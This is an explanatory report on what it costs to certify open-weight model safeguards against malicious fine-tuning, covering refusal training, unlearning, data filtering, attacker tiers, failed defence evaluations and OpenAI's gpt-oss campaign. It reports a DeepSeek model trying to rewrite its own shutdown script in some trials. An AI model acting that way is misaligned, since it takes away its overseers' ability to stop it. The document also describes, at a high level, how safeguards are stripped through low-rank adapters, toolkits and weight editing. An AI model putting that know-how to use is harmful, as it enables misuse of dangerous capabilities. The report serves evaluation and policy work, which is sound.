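# What it costs to certify open-weight AI safeguards against malicious fine-tuning, and who should pay

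## What would a certificate against malicious fine-tuning certify?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and people reach it through an app or a programming interface. Companies often call open-weight models "open source", though most of these releases leave out the training data and code, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the safety organisation Concordia AI with the Chinese developer Z.AI.

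The leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute, cited in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). A developer who finds a fault in a closed model can patch or withdraw it, but nobody can recall open weights that thousands of people have already copied, and any of those people can train the model further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes safeguards as much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

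A certificate would be a formal statement, by a body other than the developer, that a model passed a specified test against a specified attacker. A skilled team would first have to fine-tune the model as a malicious actor would, then measure the result. The cost of this work depends on what the certificate claims.

### Fine-tuning and the safeguards it attacks

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new data or tasks. Most of it is harmless, as when a hospital adapts a model to its own paperwork. Malicious fine-tuning uses the same techniques but aims to remove a model's safeguards or increase its ability to do harm.

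Full fine-tuning can change every weight. The training software has to hold the whole model in memory, plus several extra numbers for each weight, so a large model needs many processors. Low-rank adapters need much less memory because they leave the original weights alone and learn a small correction to them. For a layer with a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of rank 16 learns two grids of 4,096 by 16. These contain about 131,000 numbers in all, less than 1% of the full count, and the model adds the product of the two grids to the original grid.

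In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. This can build skills for which nobody has written example answers, but generating the attempts takes a lot of computing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers used it on their own open-weight model, gpt-oss.

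The most common safeguard these techniques attack is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on examples of declining dangerous requests. The model learns to refuse, but the dangerous information remains in it. A small number of harmful training examples can undo the refusals, according to Tse and colleagues, and even ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning can weaken them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

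In unlearning, the developer targets dangerous knowledge directly by training a finished model to perform badly on that subject while keeping its other abilities intact. These defences have a poor record under attack. Researchers who propose them often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but the strongest resistance that Casper and colleagues could find against outside attackers lasted several hundred training steps. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because a step usually covers a batch of examples. The gap is still a fair argument for having someone other than the inventor test a defence.

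The remaining approach is to filter the training data so that the model never reads the dangerous material. The evidence for this approach is better, though mixed. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues built a set of models called Deep Ignorance on training data from which they had filtered biohazard text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises the result as more than ten times the resistance of methods applied after training. But Casper and colleagues report that one version of filtering did little for gpt-oss, and they suspect that the details of implementation matter a great deal.

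A certificate for an open-weight model can count only the safeguards in the weights. It can't count the protection that closed-model companies rely on most, which is separate software that filters prompts and answers on the company's servers. These filters don't come with the weights, and if a developer publishes one alongside them, users can choose not to run it. Losing the filters can make a large difference. When Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). In line with this, DeepSeek's new policy is that when it plans to open a model, it will test that model without server-side protection, as 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

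### Two claims that are easy to confuse

A certificate could certify either of two claims. The *survival claim* is that a safeguard still works after a stated attack. The *threshold claim* is that the model stays below some level of dangerous ability even after an attacker has removed the safeguard and trained the model to be as harmful as possible.

Suppose a university lab wants to release a small model called Heron, which refuses 98 out of 100 requests for help with dangerous pathogens. The lab would like a certificate that Heron will still refuse at least 90 after an attacker fine-tunes it for up to 50 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI processor used for one hour). After evaluators fine-tune Heron for only two GPU hours, it refuses four of the 100 requests, far short of the 90 the certificate would require.

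The evaluators then measure what the attacker has gained. They use 200 laboratory problems written by biologists, and everyone has agreed in advance that a model that solves 60% of them would be dangerous. Heron solves 22% with its refusals removed, and 29% after the evaluators spend their other 48 hours training it on relevant biology. It will now answer any question, but its answers would not help a would-be poisoner much, and it passes on the threshold claim because its score is below 60%.

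A bigger model might show the opposite result. Its refusals could hold for the full 50 hours while it retained the ability to solve 80% of the problems, and the first attacker with 500 hours would gain all of that ability. With filtered training data, the two claims are nearly the same, because the safeguard is the model's lack of the relevant ability.

A certificate that a model's safeguards survive malicious fine-tuning has to state the fine-tuning budget it covers, because Casper and colleagues note that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They also note that an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A certificate covering an attack of that size could therefore be accurate even if the safeguards would stop hardly anyone.

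The threshold claim comes closer to what the public presumably cares about, and Tse and colleagues in effect favour it. They want evaluators to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get it to do through fine-tuning, regardless of how it behaves at release. The threshold is the weak point, because no one has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models, they write. One workaround is to compare the model with what is already available, on the reasoning that a release adds little danger if equally capable models can already be downloaded. But that baseline changes with every release, and many small increases in danger, each acceptable by comparison with the last, can add up to a large one.

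There is also a limit on what testing can establish. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give the survival claim a mathematical form. Let τ(A) be the number of training updates that an attack A needs before the model performs the harmful task to a set standard. A certificate is then a number B for which

B ≤ τ(A) for every attack A in a stated family.

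The guarantee covers only the attacks in the family, so a wider family makes it more valuable but harder to give. Evaluators who work by experiment get one value of τ from each attack they run. The smallest value they find may well be higher than the true minimum for the family, because they may not have tried the fastest attack. A campaign (the whole set of attacks, with their data, training runs and capability tests) can therefore disprove a certificate but cannot prove it. The money pays for a narrower finding, that a competent team with this much computing and time did not break the safeguards.

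A single untried attack can change the verdict on a safeguard. Rosati and colleagues compared the filtered Deep Ignorance model with an unfiltered one under the same short attack of 293 updates. The filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the hazardous training questions and the unfiltered one 68.9%, much as filtering's supporters would expect. But when they first altered the filtered model's weights, in a way that took little compute and left its answers exactly the same, it reached 69.3% after the attack. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance.

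The experiment does not fully support that claim. On questions held back from training, the altered filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one scored 60.0%. Some of the gap therefore remained, but with three runs per setting, the results vary too much to tell whether it is real. The attack was also brief. The paper's mathematical result probably matters more for certification. The team constructed a model that carries no information about the harmful task and still recovers the ability in one update. Proof of clean training data is therefore not enough for a certificate. If it were, certification would be cheap, because there would be no attack campaign to pay for.

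### What the money pays for

A campaign that could support either claim goes through roughly these stages:

1. *Defining the attacker.* The evaluators decide whom they are simulating, with what budget, what harm they are looking for and what result counts as a pass. This takes expert time and almost no computing.

2. *Collecting data.* The attack needs training material and the later tests need questions. In biology, both call for specialists and careful handling. Casper and colleagues cite a run of studies in which the choice of fine-tuning data had a large effect on whether an attack worked, so evaluators who skimp here may pass a model that a better-prepared attacker would break.

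3. *Running the attacks.* This is where the GPU hours go. One attack is really many, because its success depends on settings such as the learning rate, and evaluators have to repeat it across a range of them, a procedure called a hyperparameter sweep. Trying everything is out of reach, and researchers do not yet know which combinations they could safely skip.

4. *Testing the resulting models.* Every promising attack leaves behind a modified model, which somebody must test for dangerous ability and for general competence (an attack that wrecks the model is no great threat). The tests should include access to documents or web search. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model ignorant of biothreats could still answer questions about them when given a text containing the answer.

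5. *Outside review.* People who did not run the attacks check whether the attacks were strong enough. A feeble campaign and a robust model produce the same reassuring numbers.

6. *Writing the report.* Readers need the attacker, the budget, the results and the conditions under which the conclusion holds, while the details that would help a real attacker stay out of the public version.

The report should also carry an expiry date. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that audit findings should lapse automatically once their assumptions stop holding. They have closed models in mind, where the product keeps changing. Released weights don't change, but attack methods and the tools people can connect to a model improve, so a certificate issued in 2026 might provide little assurance by 2028.

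### What certification is not, and who offers it

A benchmark score measures how a model, normally the version the developer released, does on a fixed set of questions. For an open-weight model, the score is only a lower bound on the worst case, because an attacker's modified version may do much better. Tse and colleagues therefore ask for simulated attacks as well as benchmarks.

A methodology review comes closer to certification. Outside experts read how the developer attacked its own model and judge whether the approach was sound, without rerunning any of the attacks. They can catch a weak test design, but they depend on the developer for the results. Brundage and colleagues define *evaluation* as any activity that measures a system's properties and *verification* as confirming that a specific claim is true. Certification needs both, along with a published standard and an independent body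 willing to vouch for the result.

As of early December 2026, no known body issues such a certificate. DeepSeek's policy, published on 3 December, is a set of internal rules that sorts models into three risk tiers and requires a committee of the company's own staff to approve the release of weights in the upper two. Testing with the server-side filters off is also milder than malicious fine-tuning, because it leaves the model's own refusals in place. DeepSeek did commission the Concordia AI evaluation from outside, as 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, but it assessed a single model and was not part of a certification scheme.

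As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release, and no standard procedure for such tests existed. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One met all four of the evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none. Many releases have no tamper-resistant safeguards for a survival certificate to cover. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Google's Gemma family, among others, as having none.

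The institutions that might one day certify safeguards are mostly still proposals. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors, but it focuses mainly on closed models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) proposes that American labs release open-weight models on a schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations, in exchange for protection from antitrust law. The US government has a voluntary review for new frontier models, but it reportedly exempts open-weight models made by US companies (Hess 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

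## How strong an attacker must the test simulate?

A certificate has to specify the attacker it covers, and that choice largely sets the price. Makers of safes already work this way. A TL-15 rating means that a safe will hold for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools. Buyers understand that a thief with better tools or more time might still get in. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) recommends that AI developers likewise describe exactly which attacks a safeguard can resist, and that evaluators then search hard for ways to break it within those limits.

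Evaluators can cheaply copy an attack by one programmer who rents a processor for an afternoon. To simulate a team of engineers and biologists with private data and months to work, they have to hire similar people and collect similar data. This may well cost them more than it would cost the real team, which can stop at the first method that works.

### Why a pass costs more than a failure

Suppose the lab behind Heron, the small model in the earlier example, adds a new defence and again asks for a certificate against 50 GPU hours of fine-tuning. The evaluators run one attack within that limit, and Heron largely stops refusing harmful requests. This disproves the claim that the defence survives, and anyone can confirm the result by repeating the attack with the same settings. The evaluators can therefore write a short report and charge little.

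If Heron withstands an attack, the testers learn very little about whether it would withstand a different one. They have tried only one method, with one dataset, one group of settings and one random seed (a number that fixes chance details, such as the order of the training examples). So they change the seed and try again, then change the settings, the data and the method.

Chance alone can make this expensive. If an attack works with probability p on each run, the probability that n runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. If an attack breaks Heron one time in five, a single run fails 80% of the time, and five runs all fail 33% of the time. The evaluators need 14 runs to bring the risk of missing the attack below 5%, while an attacker who keeps trying succeeds after five runs on average. A fragile model may fail early in testing, but a robust one uses up the whole budget, so a certifier who quotes a fixed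 price has to allow for the full set of runs.

Prompting a model gives only a lower bound on the worst case, as Che (2025) points out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Fine-tuning the model gets closer. Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering supplies a tighter upper bound. That may be fair as an estimate of what someone could get by prompting, but each fine-tuning attack gives only another lower bound on what someone could get by fine-tuning.

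### What a few hundred dollars can do

In 2023, Simon Lermen and two colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, for under $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). They used low-rank adapters on a single graphics card and cut the model's refusal rate to roughly 1%, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI from CTC at West Point.

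*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) later made this kind of attack easier to repeat, with software that strips a model's safeguards and measures the difference. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 models on 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers. Most of the original models had complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, and the stripped ones complied with up to 95%. A machine with eight H100s (Nvidia data-centre processors) could handle models of up to about 300 billion weights. For the largest Llama, with 405 billion, the team had to write separate code and use a compressed copy.

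The toolkit also includes a method that edits the weights directly and needs no training. It takes less computing power than fine-tuning and seems to do less damage to the model. The fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points worse on harmless trivia questions, while the edited ones did about as well as the originals.

Safeguards are harder to strip from larger models, though size hasn't been much of a barrier so far. CTC at West Point reports that people have stripped safeguards from large open-weight systems within days of release, and have demonstrated targeted removal on Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. It is not publicly known whether the newest and largest releases resist the same treatment, but CTC estimates that a competent team could find out in a few weeks.

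Some safeguards fail without any attack. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 shortly before the company released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop software exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. A survival certificate could not have covered that category of harm, because there was no working safeguard to certify.

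### Four kinds of attacker

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers. The first two columns below come from their framework, and the third is a rough estimate of what each tier would mean for an evaluator.

| Attacker | What they have | What evaluators would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Existing software, published jailbreaks (prompts that get round refusals) and ready-made bypass tools | Try known prompts and tools on the released model |
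| Skilled developers | One machine, with public tools for fine-tuning and model editing | Run the standard attacks over a modest range of settings |
| Professional teams | Engineers who can retrain the full model and build agents around it | Add full fine-tuning, wider sweeps and tests with tools |
| Well-resourced actors | Expertise, private data, money and computing comparable to a developer's | Add large-scale training on specialist data, with experts to judge the results |

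Most people who download a model belong in the top row, but a professional team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result for them to download. CTC at West Point notes that stripped models already circulate on the same public repositories as the originals. A certificate that covers only attacks by skilled developers therefore gives little assurance if a stronger team can break the safeguard and is willing to share its work.

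Not every test has to simulate a government. People who remove refusals often publish the result, but a state that had trained a model on secret weapons data would presumably keep the model to itself. That state would be dangerous, though it would probably add little to what everyone else can do. Tse and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning and running the largest models takes a lot of computing and skill, so the risk from frontier models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But according to the CTC at West Point article, somebody could run a frontier model with its safeguards removed as an online service from a permissive country. Its users would then need neither the hardware nor the skill.

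One way to choose the attacker's budget is to raise it until the results level off, as *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) recommends. This lets evaluators decide when to stop without guessing who the attacker is. But the results may level off because the evaluators have run out of good ideas, and nobody can predict how much the testing will cost.

A cheaper option is to simulate a weaker attacker and demand a wider safety margin. Heron scored 29% on laboratory problems after a small campaign, where the danger threshold was 60%. A certifier who could not afford a professional-grade attack might lower the threshold to 40% to leave room for what a stronger team could add. Tse and colleagues support the general idea that open-weight models need lower thresholds than closed ones. But someone has to run strong attacks on at least a few models before anyone knows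 how wide the margin should be.

### How tests have misled their readers

A large budget doesn't help much if evaluators use it badly. Qi and colleagues re-examined two defences from 2024. RepNoise is meant to turn a model's internal representations of harmful questions into noise. Its inventors reported that the model still refused more than 90% of such questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) makes a model unlearn weapons-related knowledge and then hardens it against simulated attacks. Its inventors claimed that it resisted 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Both defences failed when Qi and colleagues tested them, mostly with kinds of attack that the inventors said they had covered.

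Some of the defences' original success was luck. The test code for RepNoise always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful of the five runs left the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one. They then repeated three attacks from TAR's original evaluation, two of which had no effect there. TAR had lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology to about 25%, the same as guessing. For all three attacks, the most successful of five runs brought the score back above 60%, close to where it was before the defence.

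Software and settings also mattered. A popular public training program broke the defences more consistently than the inventors' own code, and a small change to the training schedule made an erratic attack on TAR reliable.

The results also depended on how evaluators measured them. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on the biology questions in the benchmark's standard format, but over 45% when evaluators used the model's normal chat format and read its full answers. The inventors' revised version no longer had this weakness, but it often produced gibberish in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also solved only 5% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 74% for the original model. Evaluators who tested only for hazardous knowledge would have mistaken the gibberish for evidence of safety.

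Averaging results across attacks can also hide the result that matters most, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. TAR's inventors tested it against 28 "adversaries", but 20 of them were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used low-rank adapters, and both broke the defence, but two failures barely change an average over 28 tests.

Qi and colleagues' attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps, a fifth of the number its inventors said it could withstand. Cases like these help explain why defences prove so much weaker under outside attack than their inventors claim. Even the record of several hundred steps is unusual. According to Casper and colleagues, leading methods for refusal training and unlearning have consistently failed within dozens of steps, and defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

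Testing more attacks makes certification more expensive. Qi and colleagues list six attack configurations for TAR, and their experiments used five seeds and two training programs. Testing every combination would take 60 training runs for this one defence on a model with 8 billion weights, not counting variations in question format. Skipping most of these runs would save money but might miss the most successful attack.

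### What unit should the certificate use?

Researchers usually count an attacker's effort in training steps, but whoever runs the attack decides how much data goes into each step. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) used eight passages of text per step, while most of the TAR attacks by Qi and colleagues used 64. Five hundred steps would mean 4,000 passages in the first study and 32,000 in the second. Inconsistent metrics like this make results hard to compare, a problem that *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) was designed to fix.

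Counting tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, deals with the difference in step size but ignores the size of the model. Counting computing operations covers both. A common approximation puts the cost of full fine-tuning at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from about two operations per weight to process a token and another four to work out how the weights should change. Dahlgren and Muhamed's 500-step attack used at most 8.2 million tokens. On a model with 8 billion weights, that comes to about 3.9 × 10¹⁷ operations. A processor that sustained 400 trillion operations per second would finish in about 16 minutes, and a model with 70 billion weights would take it nearly two and a half hours.

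Measuring the computing an attack needs also reveals differences that success rates hide. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) borrows the security concept of a work factor, the effort an attacker must spend to break a system. It studies jailbreak prompts rather than fine-tuning, but its lesson probably applies to both. Against one model with no safety training, three kinds of attack all succeeded every time within ten tries, yet the most demanding needed 6.4 times as much computing as the least demanding to reach a 50% success rate. In another model family, going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights multiplied the computing needed by 20 for the most demanding attack but by only 2.8 for the least demanding. A certifier who tested only the most demanding attack would have greatly overestimated the larger model's resistance. The computing needed also varied about fivefold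 between categories of harm within one model, so a single computing budget for "harmful requests" could conceal a weak spot.

Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test attacks designed around a particular defence, which would probably have needed less computing to succeed. More importantly for fine-tuning, a count of computing operations leaves out the work of finding good training data and the attacker's skill. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need for training data holds attackers back. If data is the main obstacle, a certificate that covers only computing would leave out the hardest part of an attack.

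Limits stated in dollars are easier for most readers to understand, but prices change, so $500 may buy a stronger attack in 2028 than in 2026. Expert hours probably matter most to an evaluator's budget and are the hardest to estimate, because two specialists may need very different amounts of time and a public toolkit can cut weeks of work to an afternoon. A sensible certificate would state separate limits on computing operations, expert hours and access to data, and include a dated dollar estimate for nonspecialists.

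It should also record when the safeguard failed. Dahlgren and Muhamed note that a model which holds for 400 steps is much more resistant than one which gives way at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. They test the model every 100 steps and calculate

TRI = ∫ S(t) × K(t) dt,

where S is the model's error rate on hazardous biology questions, K is its accuracy on general ones and t is the point reached in the attack. TAR came last of 11 models on this measure because its general ability collapsed. The score is useful for catching defences that work by breaking the model, but it would make a poor pass mark. The top two places went to small models with no special tamper defence, and a good average over the whole attack could still include a dangerous moment. Someone worried about misuse needs to know the most dangerous point that the attack reached.

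### If cheap attacks work, why pay for expensive ones?

An obvious objection to this spending is that if someone can strip a model's safeguards with $200 and a public toolkit, an expensive test campaign seems to confirm what everybody knows.

The objection is largely right for refusals. A certifier can run the standard attacks on a refusal-trained model, see them succeed and stop there. Because a skilled developer can already remove the refusals, simulating a well-resourced attacker would not change the verdict that they don't survive fine-tuning.

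The threshold claim is different, because removing refusals makes a model comply with harmful requests but doesn't make it more capable. Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing refusals from the Llama models hardly changed their scores on hazardous biology questions, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest. The same cheap attack therefore exposed very different levels of knowledge. Wallace and colleagues needed only mild tuning to bring gpt-oss's refusals close to zero, then spent most of their effort making the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Kimi K3's safeguards allowed offensive cyber work from the start, but the two government institutes still had to measure how well it could do that work. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the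 best American models reached 28.5.

Missing knowledge is also harder to restore than refusals are to remove, at least in some fields. Casper and colleagues conclude from recent studies, including Deep Ignorance, that filtering an entire scientific domain from the training data can build a fairly durable safeguard, while filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests, does not. An evaluator still has to check that the knowledge is missing. Training a model defended with RepNoise on just 100 harmless examples restored much of its harmful question-answering, which suggests that the defence had hidden the ability without removing it.

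The reply also doesn't prove that raising a model's abilities is always expensive. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* reports that eight H100 GPU hours were enough to improve a hacking agent significantly. Evaluators should probably start with the cheap attacks and test what the model can do once its safeguards are removed. If it falls far below the danger threshold, a modest campaign with a wide margin may be enough. If it comes close, they need to simulate at least a professional team. For models that match or exceed the best closed ones, they should simulate the well-resourced actor that Tse and colleagues have in mind.

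## What did OpenAI's campaign against gpt-oss take?

The best-documented attempt to simulate a well-resourced attacker is OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss before it released the weights in August 2025. OpenAI attacked only the larger of the two gpt-oss models. That model has 116.8 billion weights but uses only 5.1 billion of them, called active parameters, for each token, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Active parameters determine most of the computing cost, so the model is cheap to attack for its size.

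OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could train gpt-oss to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. "High" is a level in the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous abilities. In biology, it means giving a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance the biology capabilities of open-weight models.

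### An assumed budget, not a bill

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning and the ability to collect specialist data. The attacker also had a high computing budget, for example "7 figures USD in GPU hours". That figure is the hypothetical attacker's budget, not the cost of the study. OpenAI has not published what its own team spent, or how many GPU hours, staff and weeks the work took. The paper has five authors, who thank eight colleagues for hands-on help.

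The attacker's seven-figure budget could be anywhere from $1 million to just under $10 million. OpenAI reports that the original training run for the larger model took 2.1 million H100 hours. At an illustrative $2 per hour, that would be $4.2 million, so the attacker's budget could in principle exceed the computing cost of the original run. The researchers still assumed that this attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch. The budget makes more sense as a generous ceiling than as an estimate of what the attack needs. Outside reviewers asked OpenAI to be clearer about attackers' resources. The company clarified its wording but left cost estimates for later.

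An attacker could be stronger than this one. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's methods, gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss and publishes the new weights for others to build on. OpenAI did not ask its reviewers to consider that case.

### What went into the attack

The campaign relied mainly on OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software, which the company also uses to train its reasoning models. The team started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. This almost eliminated its refusals, and it still scored about as well as before on a general science test.

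To make the model as capable as possible in biology, the team continued the training with a mix of data:

- public biology and chemistry datasets, including questions about hazardous knowledge;
- internal datasets, one of them about the practical know-how that laboratory workers rarely write down, which OpenAI made with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific;
- laboratory protocols from the internet, into which OpenAI's o3 model had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find;
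- the browsing data that OpenAI had used to train Deep Research, its web-research tool;
- the unsafe requests from the first stage.

The team inserted the errors because early experiments had shown that gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. They also trained the model to search the web while it worked through a problem, because browsing had substantially raised earlier models' scores on biological risk tests. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of this data probably takes more expertise than a novice has.

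For hacking, the team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a command line, standard security tools and a web browser. Solutions to many of these challenges are online, so the team had o3 list the websites that carried them and then blocked those sites. The team kept the professional-level challenges out of training to use in the final test.

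Testing the results took separate work. OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs answer one set of laboratory questions to set a human baseline. For another test, scientists wrote up more than 100 protocols that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. The team kept 52, and 12 more PhD experts answered questions about them. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four automated biology tests on the fine-tuned model, gave it biological design tasks, and manually tried to get dangerous help from it. OpenAI's hacking test set had more than 100 challenges, and each model tried each one 16 times, so a model that took the full set made over 1,600 attempts.

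### What the attack achieved

Fine-tuning raised gpt-oss's score most on long-form questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts' score of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still scored below the median expert's 42% at finding errors in published laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

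OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below High. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on practical laboratory knowledge and scored lower on all the others. The two models scored about the same on average in SecureBio's automated tests, though OpenAI summarises SecureBio's wider assessment as finding gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough.

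The hacking campaign achieved much less. Scores on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed three points below o3's. No version of the model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues also tried other methods, such as training on another model's successful solutions and having the model choose the best of several next steps, but none raised scores by more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set, which might be practical for an attacker searching public code but risky for one trying to stay hidden on a live network.

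They attribute the poor return partly to the model they started with. It had never refused the hacking tasks, and it rarely used the browser. It usually failed for general reasons, such as giving up too early or misjudging how long a command would take, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively on that sort of work before the campaign.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so a team with much less computing power might have found most of the danger in this model at lower cost. But an attacker might gain more from further training a model whose developer had a weaker training system than OpenAI's.

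### Why OpenAI released a model whose refusals had failed

Fine-tuning had removed the model's refusals, so OpenAI could not certify that its safeguards survived. It based the release instead on the claim that the fine-tuned model remained below the High capability threshold in both fields. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and reached that conclusion.

The margin below OpenAI's High threshold in biology may have been thin. METR describes o3 as close to that threshold and notes that it had beaten the expert scores in three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA, which covers errors in published protocols. By then OpenAI was also treating a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The finding that gpt-oss mostly fell short of o3 therefore offers limited reassurance, and the case for release depended heavily on one kind of laboratory skill.

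The comparison with other open-weight models also supported releasing gpt-oss. On most biology tests, at least one of them already scored about as well. Two of these competitors, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out partway through the campaign, too late for SecureBio to test them, and made gpt-oss look like less of an advance than it would have a few weeks earlier. OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune any of the competitors, so the study probably errs on the side of caution by understating how dangerous they could become and overstating what gpt-oss adds.

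Other gaps could have hidden some of the danger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small and their tools basic. They also did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They had some reason to expect little from this, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model that had seen roughly twice as much biology data. But an attacker with a seven-figure budget might well try it. They do not report how many training runs or random seeds they used, so outsiders cannot tell how hard they searched for a better result.

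In the version of the study published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Wallace and colleagues conclude that the new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited, though this is still the developer's own judgement.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked outsiders to examine its methods. METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang read an early draft of the study and details of the training data, and questioned the researchers for an hour. The early results they saw came from an attack on o4-mini. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments afterwards, taking their comments into account.

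METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. METR says OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted. METR itself counted eight as adopted and one as partly addressed, which may explain the difference. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all three reviewers, including nine of the 12 most urgent.

Some of the advice strengthened the campaign. METR wanted training data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added the protocols with inserted errors. METR also asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI switched to a corrected version after finding that an earlier one had overstated models' scores. OpenAI turned down a request to let the model keep the best of several attempts in every evaluation, saying it had partly tested this elsewhere and expected little from it.

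OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, so a recommendation to collect data for three more months would have been out of scope. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says that this process did not alter its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, because the company regards drafts as confidential.

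The most serious gap was in the criteria for a High classification. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning limits it had fixed in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. The reviewers could therefore assess whether OpenAI had attacked the model sensibly, but not whether the model had stayed below the thresholds. A certifier given the same information could hardly confirm that it had.

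### What an outside certifier would lack

A certifier trying to repeat the campaign could get the public datasets and many of the hacking challenges for free, and could hire SecureBio or a similar group. The rest would be harder to obtain. The right-hand column below is a rough judgement of what the certifier could use instead.

| Input | What OpenAI had | What a certifier could use |
|---|---|---|
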